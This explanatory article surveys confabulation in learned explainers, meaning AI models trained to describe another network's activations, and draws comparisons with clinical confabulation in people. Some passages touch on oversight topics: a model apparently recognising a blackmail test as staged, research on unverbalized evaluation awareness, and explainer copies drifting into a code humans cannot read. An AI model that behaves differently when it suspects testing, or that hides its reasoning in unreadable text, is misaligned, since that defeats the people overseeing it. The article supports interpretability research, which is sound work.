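# Confabulation in AI models trained to explain another network's internal state

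## What is a learned explainer, and what counts as confabulation in one?

A learned explainer is a language model trained to describe, in ordinary words, what is happening inside another neural network, the target model. While the target processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers. The explainer takes some of those numbers as input and outputs a few sentences about what they represent. Research groups have built such systems since about 2024, mainly to inspect AI models for things their visible output leaves out. The explainers' sentences are fluent and often informative, but many contain details with no basis in the numbers. Researchers call this confabulation, a term borrowed from clinical use.

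Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The target model, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, processed a line saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a musician whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explainer received numbers from inside Qwen but not the line itself. Its output gets a fair amount right, including that the passage ends on a person's real name and that a full stop or a continuation should follow. But it gives three different names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Another language model, acting as a judge, marked the names as contradicted when it had the source text. In a separate pass without the source, it flagged them as inconsistent with one another. If the explanation had contained only one of these names, a reader without the source would have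 had no reason to doubt it.

Two of the invented names, Gellell and Ellzell, end much like Grizzell. The numbers may have carried some trace of the spelling, though one example isn't enough to tell. But such a trace would support at most something like "a surname ending in -ell", not the full names the explainer produced.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (an unusual surname probably takes several). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, drawing on the lists for the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

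An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one token. For Qwen, Lek and colleagues used the output of the twenty-first layer. When they tested what an explanation conveys about a text, they took the activation at the text's last token. That activation contains information from the whole text, so it can reflect far more than that token.

Nobody can read an activation directly, because it consists of thousands of numbers, and individual numbers do not correspond to individual ideas. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. According to this hypothesis, the model represents more features than the activation has numbers, so the features overlap and each number helps represent many of them.

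Researchers had tools for this problem before they trained explainers. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a single property in an activation, so someone has to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose properties in advance. It breaks an activation into a few components from a large learned dictionary, but a person or another model must then work out what each component means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this need for interpretation as the reason to produce prose directly, describing the older tools' outputs as still "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret".

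A prose explanation can also mention something nobody thought to look for. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran an explainer on one such conversation and found references to Russian well before the reply began. These led them to faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with a reply still in the original language. An auditor would not have had a probe ready to test whether the model suspected the user was really Russian.

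### A copy that describes the original

Most learned explainers use one of two designs. An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as whether the target model believes it is being tested, and outputs an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes an activation without a question. Its verbalizer turns the activation into text, and its reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training favours text from which the reconstructor can closely rebuild the original activation.

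In both designs, the explainer usually starts as a copy of the target. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle as a copy of the base model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, on question-answering tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of their autoencoder as copies of the target. Copying is convenient but not required, though it seems to matter a good deal. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on activations from the model Llama and tested them on six types of simple fact, such as a country's currency. An explainer that began as a copy of Llama got between 41% and 84% right, depending on the type of fact, while one that began as a different model, Ministral, never got above 20%.

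A copy also has the target's knowledge of the world and its ability to continue a passage plausibly. Given a faint hint that a text concerns a stage name, it can write the rest of a believable passage about one.

The explainer and its target soon become different networks, because training changes the explainer while the target stays frozen. The explainer also receives only one activation, while the target had the whole conversation. It is therefore imprecise to describe the arrangement as a model explaining itself, though people sometimes do because the two share an origin. Anthropic's announcement, for example, describes training Claude to explain "its own activations".

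Using a learned explainer is different from asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, and from inspecting its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that a chain of thought can influence what the model does next, whereas an explainer's text is produced afterwards by a separate model and never affects the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see a possible advantage in this separation, since a verbalizer might report honestly on a target that would not report honestly on itself. The drawback is that a single sentence can mix knowledge from both networks, and the text doesn't show which one a given detail came from.

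### Faithful and plausible

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that names bird species in photographs and explains its answers. The paper distinguishes explanations that justify an output (this is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes) from those that report how the network arrived at it (because "filter 2 has a high activation"). Hendricks and colleagues chose to build a system that gives the first kind.

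Most later work uses the vocabulary of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with something close to a learned explainer, a separate text generator that learns from examples of written explanations. They observe that such training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

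They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, it may be worse than having none, because the judge now relies on the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. This is a problem for anyone evaluating explainers, because the most natural test is to read the output and see whether it seems right.

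The distinction needs two adjustments to fit explainers. First, Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about the reasoning behind a decision, but an explainer may also describe what an activation represents partway through the computation, whether or not it later affects the output. A faithful explanation is then one that is true of the state or process it describes. Second, faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. The explanation of the Jonn Hart line is right about the subject of the passage and wrong about the name, so simply calling it "unfaithful" would ignore what it gets right.

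### Three ways for a claim to go wrong

An explainer's claim can be false about the input text, as the musician's invented names are, or about the target's state or reasoning. It can also be true but only a guess that the explainer would have made regardless of what the activation contained.

A made-up case, extending an example from Šekrst and Geld, shows how these differ when checked. Suppose the target processes a letter rejecting a job applicant, and the explainer outputs three claims: that the letter contains the word "unfortunately", that the model is deciding to soften bad news, and that the letter thanks the applicant for applying.

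Anyone who has the letter can check in seconds whether it contains "unfortunately". If it doesn't, the claim is false.

Nothing in the letter shows whether the model is deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld imagine a rival claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, which would fit the letter just as well. To choose between them, a researcher has to intervene on the target, for instance by altering the activation and checking whether the next words become blunter, as the softening account predicts. Checking an explanation is even harder in real audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated scenario that gave it the chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined, and the explainer's output included the thought that this "feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". They looked for indirect support, for example by making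 test prompts more realistic, but they state that the model's underlying belief is not observable.

If the letter does thank the applicant, checking the explainer's claim against the text can't show whether the claim came from the activation. Nearly all rejection letters include a thank-you line, so a language model that had picked up only "rejection letter" from the activation would have made the same claim. To test whether the claim depends on more than that, a researcher could feed in the activation from a similar letter without the thanks and see whether the claim disappears. If it does, the claim is grounded, meaning that a different activation would have changed it.

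Li and colleagues illustrate this problem with a question about the home country of a person called Alice. The explainer might draw on what the target has learned about Alice, or it might recover only her name from the activation and fill in the country from its own knowledge. If both models have learned the same fact, as they mostly have when the explainer is a copy of the target, the answer is correct either way, but in the second case it provides no information about the target. Ideally, an explainer provides privileged information, meaning facts about the target that the target's input and output text do not give.

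Questions make guessing easier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that if someone had asked an oracle whether the target had inferred that its user was Russian, the oracle could have given a plausible answer from the question alone. In one of their tests, on a query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently produced an unrelated rationale about memorable brand names, in which users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds.

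Most measurements come from checks against the text, because these take much less effort than the others. Lek and colleagues' judge does not assess claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure confabulation only in claims about the input. Even for claims about the input, the text is only a proxy for the target model's internal state. The target can misread its input, and an explainer that faithfully described the misreading would make a false claim about the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this gap by using the term "contextual confabulation" for claims that the source text contradicts or fails to support.

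### Why "confabulation"

As a working definition, an explainer confabulates when it makes a fluent claim, presented as a report of the target model's state, that the evidence in the activation does not support. The thank-you line is a confabulation if the explainer guessed it, even if it is true. If the target misread the text and the explainer faithfully reports that misreading, the report is not a confabulation, even though it does not fit the text.

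"Lying" would be the wrong word for these errors, because it implies that the explainer had the right answer and gave another to mislead. Nothing about the Jonn Hart case suggests that the explainer had "Di'Jonn Grizzell" available, and NLA training scores the text on how well it lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, with no separate reward for truth or deceit. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes the same argument about ordinary chatbots. Its original title called such errors lies, and its author still has some sympathy for that framing because the AI "knows what it's doing". He dropped it because a model that answers "John Smith" has no better answer to hold back. The case against "lying" looks even stronger for an explainer, because one activation may be all the evidence it has.

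In medicine, confabulation means giving a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. The comparison between learned explainers and patients who confabulate is about how their accounts look from outside, and it assumes no shared mechanism.

"Hallucination" is the more familiar word, and some researchers, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, use it interchangeably with "confabulation" when describing explainers. But it has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) trace how its meaning broadened from text that is unfaithful to a given source, to factual errors, to almost any faulty output. They reviewed papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

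Their own proposal treats confabulation as one type of hallucination. A model's confident wrong answer is a confabulation if rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing how the model samples its words never produces the right answer or an admission of doubt. If some variant does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, reasoning that the model had the knowledge all along. This distinction works for questions with known answers but transfers poorly to explainers, partly because it requires the answer to be wrong. A lucky guess about Alice's country would not be a hallucination by their definition, yet someone who took it as evidence of what the target has learned would be mistaken about where the answer came from.

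## What does confabulation look like in people, and how is it caught?

Clinicians have described confabulation since the 1880s, mainly in people who have lost memory through brain damage. The classic example is Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients can be alert, talk normally and keep most of their intelligence while remembering almost nothing of the past weeks. Some of them still give an answer when asked about those weeks.

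*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes one such patient, C, a 61-year-old man whom a neighbour had found collapsed on the pavement. It was August, some time in the early 2000s, but C said that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because the brother had emigrated, but the brother was visiting him every week. C also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held about 30 years earlier.

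Patients like C believe what they say, which is why Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls the symptom "honest lying". Other people may think the patient is lying deliberately. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* opens with a 73-year-old man whose nursing-home aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker" for the stories he told about them. He had been a well-liked businessman until a stroke damaged his memory.

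Most confabulations are plausible. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) put implausible ones at under 5% of the total in their group's studies. They compare two women's answers to the question of how their illness began. A 67-year-old with Korsakoff's syndrome said she had a sore throat, couldn't swallow, and stayed home from school while her mother called the doctor. A 33-year-old recalling the onset of meningitis said she woke with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. The first answer sounds wrong only to someone who knows the woman's age and diagnosis.

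People can confabulate without having amnesia. In Anton's syndrome, people blinded by damage to the brain's visual areas deny that they are blind. Moscovitch reports that such patients may describe in detail a person they believe they are looking at, when nobody is there. Anyone else in the room can see the mistake at once, so it is much easier to catch than a false memory of a school day.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

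In 1987 Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation, and most later work uses or disputes his distinction. Provoked confabulation occurs when someone is asked a question or given a memory test, and he regarded it as a normal response to a faulty memory. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting. He attributed it to frontal lobe damage on top of amnesia, which lets memories and associations surface out of context.

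That leaves open whether spontaneous confabulation is a more severe form of the provoked kind. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) examined this question in 16 people with severe amnesia. It measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a list. It classed patients as confabulating spontaneously only if they had at some point acted on their false beliefs. For example, a man who said he was due to address parliament would count only if he had done something like pack a suitcase for the trip.

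Six patients met the condition, and they produced no more false words than the other ten. One of them, a 58-year-old woman, produced none, but she walked out of a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although all her children were adults. Another patient produced 37 false words, mostly traceable to other tests she had taken, but she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Schnider and colleagues concluded that producing false words on tests and acting on false beliefs are separate disorders.

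But their measure of provoked confabulation, a count of false words in a list, was narrow. It doesn't really capture the behavior of a third patient, who invented unrealistic plans for her day whenever someone asked about them and never tried to carry them out. A later review, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013), separated such "momentary" confabulations in conversation from intrusions in memory tests.

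Learned explainers are closer to provoked than to spontaneous confabulation, because they produce an account when someone runs them and don't act on it afterwards. Activation oracles are even closer because they answer questions.

### Gaps, filters and failed checks

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Moscovitch tests this against an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal damage. HW had been married for more than 30 years, according to his record, but he said it had been four months. He also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32. When the interviewer asked how he had managed that in four months, HW laughed and said they were adopted.

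Moscovitch considers the adoption story a secondary confabulation, which HW produced to reconcile two things he had already said. Gap-filling explains that story fairly well, but it doesn't explain why he first said "four months", since no inconsistency existed yet and nobody had pressed him. *Stranger than Fiction*, which discusses what appears to be the same man under the name Henry, is more favourable to gap-filling. On that reading, both answers are sincere guesses, plausible given what little he knows about his own past.

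Schnider and colleagues tested directly whether patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory. They mixed 15 ordinary questions with 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", which nobody could answer from memory. Healthy controls answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, amnesic patients without spontaneous confabulation answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients answered none of the fake questions. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate tendency to fill gaps, which the spontaneous confabulators' higher average hints at. But a general urge to fill gaps should have shown up in more of the patients. Schnider now accepts that gap-filling accounts for some momentary confabulations.

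In the same study, patients who recalled more of the word list correctly also tended to produce more false words. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients were searching a poor memory more broadly, which brought up more words of both kinds. On this view, some confabulation results from trying harder to remember rather than from covering up a failure.

Schnider attributes spontaneous confabulation to the brain's failure to filter out memories that don't belong to the present. The evidence comes from a test in which patients view a long series of pictures and say which ones they have already seen. An hour later they view the same pictures again, but different ones repeat, and they must count only repeats within the current run. Every picture is now familiar, so patients can't use familiarity alone to answer. Spontaneous confabulators made many more false identifications in the second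 run than in the first, and their scores did not overlap with those of the other amnesic patients. From recordings of brain activity in healthy people, Schnider infers that the filter acts within about 200 to 300 milliseconds, before a person recognises what the memory is. He places it in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Without this filter, a retired psychiatrist in his clinic kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see.

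Moscovitch attributes confabulation to a failure in a slower, more deliberate process. Remembering often takes an effortful search, followed by a check on whether the result makes sense. If both fail, the person gives a false answer. He considers confusion about time a symptom of this problem, since it can't explain confabulations that are inventions rather than misplaced memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte instead attribute confabulation to a distorted awareness of one's own past, present and future. They say this awareness depends on the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, and that confabulating patients keep at least part of it on one side. Schnider disputes this reading of the scans, saying that hippocampal damage in such patients is sometimes as severe as it can be.

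The philosopher William Hirstein wanted an account of confabulation that covered amnesia, Anton's syndrome and much else. In *Brain Fiction* (2005) he describes it as a tendency to make ill-grounded claims that the speaker should know are ill-grounded. Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, summarises his theory as two errors: something goes wrong with the knowledge from which a person builds an explanation, and then the person fails to detect and stop the bad result. Metapsychology's review of *Brain Fiction* objects that the theory "seems to have a stage too many". Many confabulations would be believable to someone who didn't know the patient had been in hospital for six months, so the patient may be generating them normally and only failing to check them.

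If confabulation is defined by poor grounds, a confabulation can happen to be true. A patient who has lost all track of the date may say it is Tuesday and be right by chance. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that falsity should not be part of the definition, because the same process can produce an accurate or an inaccurate memory. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also holds that confabulations can be accurate. The working definition for explainers likewise allows for true confabulations.

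### Questions with no answer

Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery measures how much a patient confabulates, and about what, using 165 questions in 11 groups of 15. Some groups cover the patient's own life, the present date and place, or personal plans, while others cover word meanings, history and the news. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016) gave it to 13 confabulating patients twice, about a year apart.

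Two of the groups contain questions that a healthy person should be unable to answer, so the correct response is "I don't know". One group covers general knowledge ("What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?") and the other covers the patient's own life ("Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?"). Any definite answer to these questions is suspect, such as C's statement that Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Answers to ordinary questions are harder to interpret, because a wrong one may be a simple mistake and a right one may be a guess.

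For the remaining questions, the examiners needed to know the facts, so they checked answers about the patients' lives with relatives. They also had to separate confabulations from plain errors, which Dalla Barba and colleagues admit takes an arbitrary decision. A wrong date counted as a confabulation only if the year was more than five years out or the day of the month was more than ten days out. For everything else, four raters judged whether the answer departed from the truth in a major way, and they agreed every time. Answers about the future also needed judgement, because there were no facts yet to check them against. For example, a patient in a wheelchair in hospital who said that he would be going to work the next day was confabulating.

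The patients gave 471 confabulations in the first session and 396 in the second, roughly a fifth of all their answers. They confabulated most about specific events in their own lives. The most common type, at a little over a third, was a habit presented as a single event, as when someone who used to go to the market every week says they went this morning. The patients did about as well on the "I don't know" questions as on basic facts about themselves, which was otherwise their best subject. This is more evidence against the idea that confabulating patients will answer anything.

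When patients had confabulated on a question in the first session, they confabulated on it again a year later 45% of the time, and 73% of those repeat confabulations were of the same type. Hearing much the same story again is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

Kopelman's results with the battery show why a comparison group matters. On questions about specific events in his life, C scored 11 for confabulation, while two healthy controls averaged zero. On the "I don't know" questions about general knowledge, he scored 1 and the controls averaged 2. On ordinary general knowledge, he scored 2 and the controls scored 5, so an examiner who used only the general-knowledge questions would have seen less confabulation from C than from the controls. On the "I don't know" questions about his own life, C scored 5, but so did a patient with frontal damage whom Kopelman classed as non-confabulating.

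### The chicken claw and the shovel

The best-known case of people explaining an action without access to its cause comes from patients who had surgery for epilepsy. To stop seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half receives the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can speak. A researcher can send a picture to one half of the brain by flashing it on one side of a screen.

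Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment that Gazzaniga and LeDoux published in 1978. The researchers showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

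The answer had to come from the left hemisphere, which had received the image of the claw but not of the snow. He could also see his left hand pointing at a shovel. His reply plausibly connected the claw and the shovel but left out the snow, which was the actual reason he had chosen the shovel. Shovels are useful for cleaning chicken sheds, so someone who heard only the conversation would have had no reason to object. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the interpreter, and he thought it also gives healthy people their sense of why they act.

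Later work suggests that the operation separates the hemispheres less completely than it had seemed. Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two people who had undergone it. Both could report, aloud or with either hand, that an object had appeared anywhere in the visual field and roughly where it was, but they could not compare two objects shown on opposite sides. If the patient with the shovel was similar, his left hemisphere may have had some faint information about the snow scene, which would weaken the claim that he had no access to the cause of his choice. The researchers could still tell that his explanation was wrong, because they knew which picture each side had received.

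### Reasons that healthy people give

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people without brain damage often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements. When asked for reasons, people rely on context and general beliefs about why people do such things. In one of their studies, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none volunteered its position as a reason.

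Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this sort of evidence compares an individual's report with an effect found only in groups. Position clearly influenced the shoppers as a group, but it may not have influenced a given shopper, who might have picked the pair on the right for some other reason and reported that reason correctly. Šekrst and Geld accept the objection but consider it less important for their purposes, because they need only the weaker claim that a coherent report isn't necessarily accurate.

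Choice blindness experiments largely avoid the problem, because the researchers know what each person chose. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. In a follow-up analysis in 2006, Johansson and colleagues compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found few systematic differences, so a reader with only the transcripts would have had little basis for telling them apart.

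People don't seem to make up all their reasons afterwards. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) studied choice blindness with a brain-computer interface, which let them compare people's reports with evidence of the decision in brain activity. The reports reflected both that internal evidence and the feedback participants received about what they had supposedly chosen. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could be highly confident in a wrong report. This may be the most useful human result for thinking about explainers, because a single report can be partly grounded in internal evidence and draw more on other sources as that evidence gets weaker.

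Ericsson and Simon distinguished between reporting what one is attending to during a task and explaining why one did something. Someone doing mental arithmetic can say "carry the two" as it comes to mind. To say why they chose that method, they have to make an inference, which can be wrong even if everything they report about the sum is right. Fox and colleagues' (2011) meta-analysis of 94 studies supports treating the two activities differently. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, whereas instructions to describe or explain their thinking were associated with changes in performance.

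Explainers' claims divide similarly. In the rejection-letter example, the claim about the word "unfortunately" is about content, and the claim about softening bad news is about purpose. But Šekrst and Geld caution that Ericsson and Simon's framework doesn't apply directly, because a verbalizer doesn't report on a task while performing it.

### How far the comparison goes

In all these cases, someone could catch the error because they had information that didn't depend on the speaker. C's brother was visiting every week. HW's file gave the length of his marriage, Gazzaniga and LeDoux had chosen the pictures, and Johansson and colleagues had seen which face each person picked. Inconsistencies can also expose a false account, as they did with HW's account and the three different names for Jonn Hart, but they can't help when a false account is consistent.

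For an explainer, the input text can serve as such a record, but claims about hidden computation usually have no such record unless researchers planted the answer beforehand. Researchers could also adapt the "I don't know" questions by asking for something the activation cannot contain and counting how often the explainer gives an answer anyway. As with the battery, this count needs a baseline.

The causes differ between people and explainers. C lost an ability, and his doctors could compare him with his earlier self. An explainer has no damaged memory. It never processed the target's input, and it has no healthy earlier version to restore. Schnider's filter separates a person's memories that belong to the present from those that don't, and there is no evidence on whether explainers have anything comparable. Hirstein's definition also fits explainers awkwardly, because it is hard to see in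 what sense an explainer "should know" that its claim has poor grounds.

An explainer also describes another network, whereas HW was talking about his own marriage. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own beliefs much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour and other cues. If he is right, human self-knowledge is closer to what an explainer does than it seems. Even so, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the human interpreter is at least in the same brain as the processes it interprets.

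Of the human cases, split-brain patients look most like an AI explainer, because one system produces the words and another produced the act, but the patient and the explainer lack different information. The patient's left hemisphere could see what the left hand did but had no access to the internal cause. An explainer receives part of the target network's internal state and usually sees nothing of what the target went on to do. Its evidence is in some ways better than the patient's, which is a reason to measure how much of that evidence reaches the explanation before assuming that the explanation is confabulated.

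Patients also tend to improve. Kopelman says spontaneous confabulation usually subsides within nine months to three years, and Schnider reports that it stops as patients regain the ability to tell current memories from old ones in the picture test. An explainer will keep making the same kinds of error until someone retrains it or changes how it is used.

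## How is an explainer trained to turn activations into prose?

Nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions of them. If one existed, training an explainer would be much like training a translation system. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as the text the target model was reading, or a test of whether a second model can reconstruct the activation from the description. The choice of substitute affects what an explainer invents, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the activation supports it.

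### Labels for single neurons

Early work explained single neurons instead of whole activations. A neuron is one unit of the network and outputs a number for each token. Researchers say it fires when that number is high. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL.

In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 without training it for the task. They ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. They gave GPT-4 these texts, with the neuron's output beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the label and some text to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the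 predicted and the real firing.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

A good score doesn't guarantee a correct label either. EleutherAI, a research group that works on similar labels, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. In a stricter test, Bills and colleagues put the simulated firing into GPT-2 and measured how much its output changed. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

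A neuron's label summarises its behaviour over many texts, so it can't describe what the target represents at one moment in one conversation. But three years later, natural language autoencoders also scored a description by how well another model could predict numbers from it.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

In 2024 two groups found that an ordinary language model could describe activations without extra training. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) wrote a prompt with a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the placeholder's activation at an early layer with the one they wanted to interpret. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the model replied as if the activation had been a message. In their main experiments, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they used five copies of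 the placeholder and started the reply themselves with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one case of a general method, in which researchers can choose any prompt, any layer and even a different model to interpret the activation. One of its prompts pairs each word in a list with itself, which encourages the model to name whatever the activation represents. Another is "Tell me facts about X".

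Neither method involves training, so there is no reward. The model just continues the text in a likely way, and it can write words that the activation does not support. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation did not store. For example, with their prompt "The capital of X is", the activation only has to identify France for the model to write "Paris". They claim only that the method shows what a model can decode from an activation with the help of its later layers.

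One of their examples is hard to interpret for this reason. They read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers and got "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression", and finally Alexander. They interpret this as the target gradually identifying who the name refers to. That may be right about the later layers. But an explainer that had recovered only the word "Great" might well write "Great Britain", so the early readings are weak evidence that the target represented Britain.

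Chen and colleagues noticed the same problem when an activation produced the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might encode the whole statement or only the mountain's name. They proposed giving each output token a relevancy score, equal to its probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. After "Mount Everest", "tourist attraction" is a likely continuation with or without the activation, so it should score close to zero.

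### Learning from questions and answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained an explainer by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. They put an instruction in front of a conversation, telling the target to behave in a particular way, and recorded activations as the target processed it. A GPT model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, and the copy was trained to produce those answers from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a language model also wrote the instructions, so the whole dataset is synthetic.

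Activation oracles extend this recipe to more kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that states which layer the activations came from, then has one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

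h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the target's activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have similar sizes. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding.

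The training set has about a million examples of three types:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or just after the activations in the source text |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | A short answer about how the target was told to behave, such as "Formal and professional" |

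The context examples come from web pages and chat logs and need no human labelling, so researchers can make as many as they like. The classification examples come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 from each. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the full set takes only about ten hours on one processor.

Training raises the probability of each example's reference answer, word by word. That answer comes from the source text or from a model that had read the instruction, and it may contain details that the activations don't. For example, an activation from the middle of an unfamiliar article can't determine the next ten words, so the oracle scores best by giving high probability to likely continuations. When someone then runs it, it outputs one of them in the same tone it would use for something it had recovered from the activation. Six in ten of its training examples involve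 predicting text this way, so much of its training rewards guessing.

This training also encourages text inversion, in which an explainer recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used single activations for two-thirds of the classification examples, because a long run of activations lets the oracle solve many of the tasks by inversion.

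Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in oracles they had first trained to reproduce the preceding text, using two or three million examples, and then fine-tuned to answer questions. In one test, the oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text.

### Learning by rebuilding the activation

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need reference answers during its main stage of training. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text, a little like checking a translation by translating it back. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must have carried a good deal of information about the activation, in some form.

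Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tell the verbalizer in its prompt that it is "a meticulous AI researcher" and ask for four or five snippets of text about a vector. They insert the activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of a token at the point in the prompt where the vector should appear. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target with all layers after the one the activation came from removed. It processes the explanation, and a small learned transformation converts its final activation into an estimate of the original. The reconstructor has no access to the source text or the original activation.

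#### The warm start

Plain copies of the target can't do either job at first. The verbalizer outputs nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In early experiments without any preparation, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving, which means the two copies had developed a code that people couldn't read.

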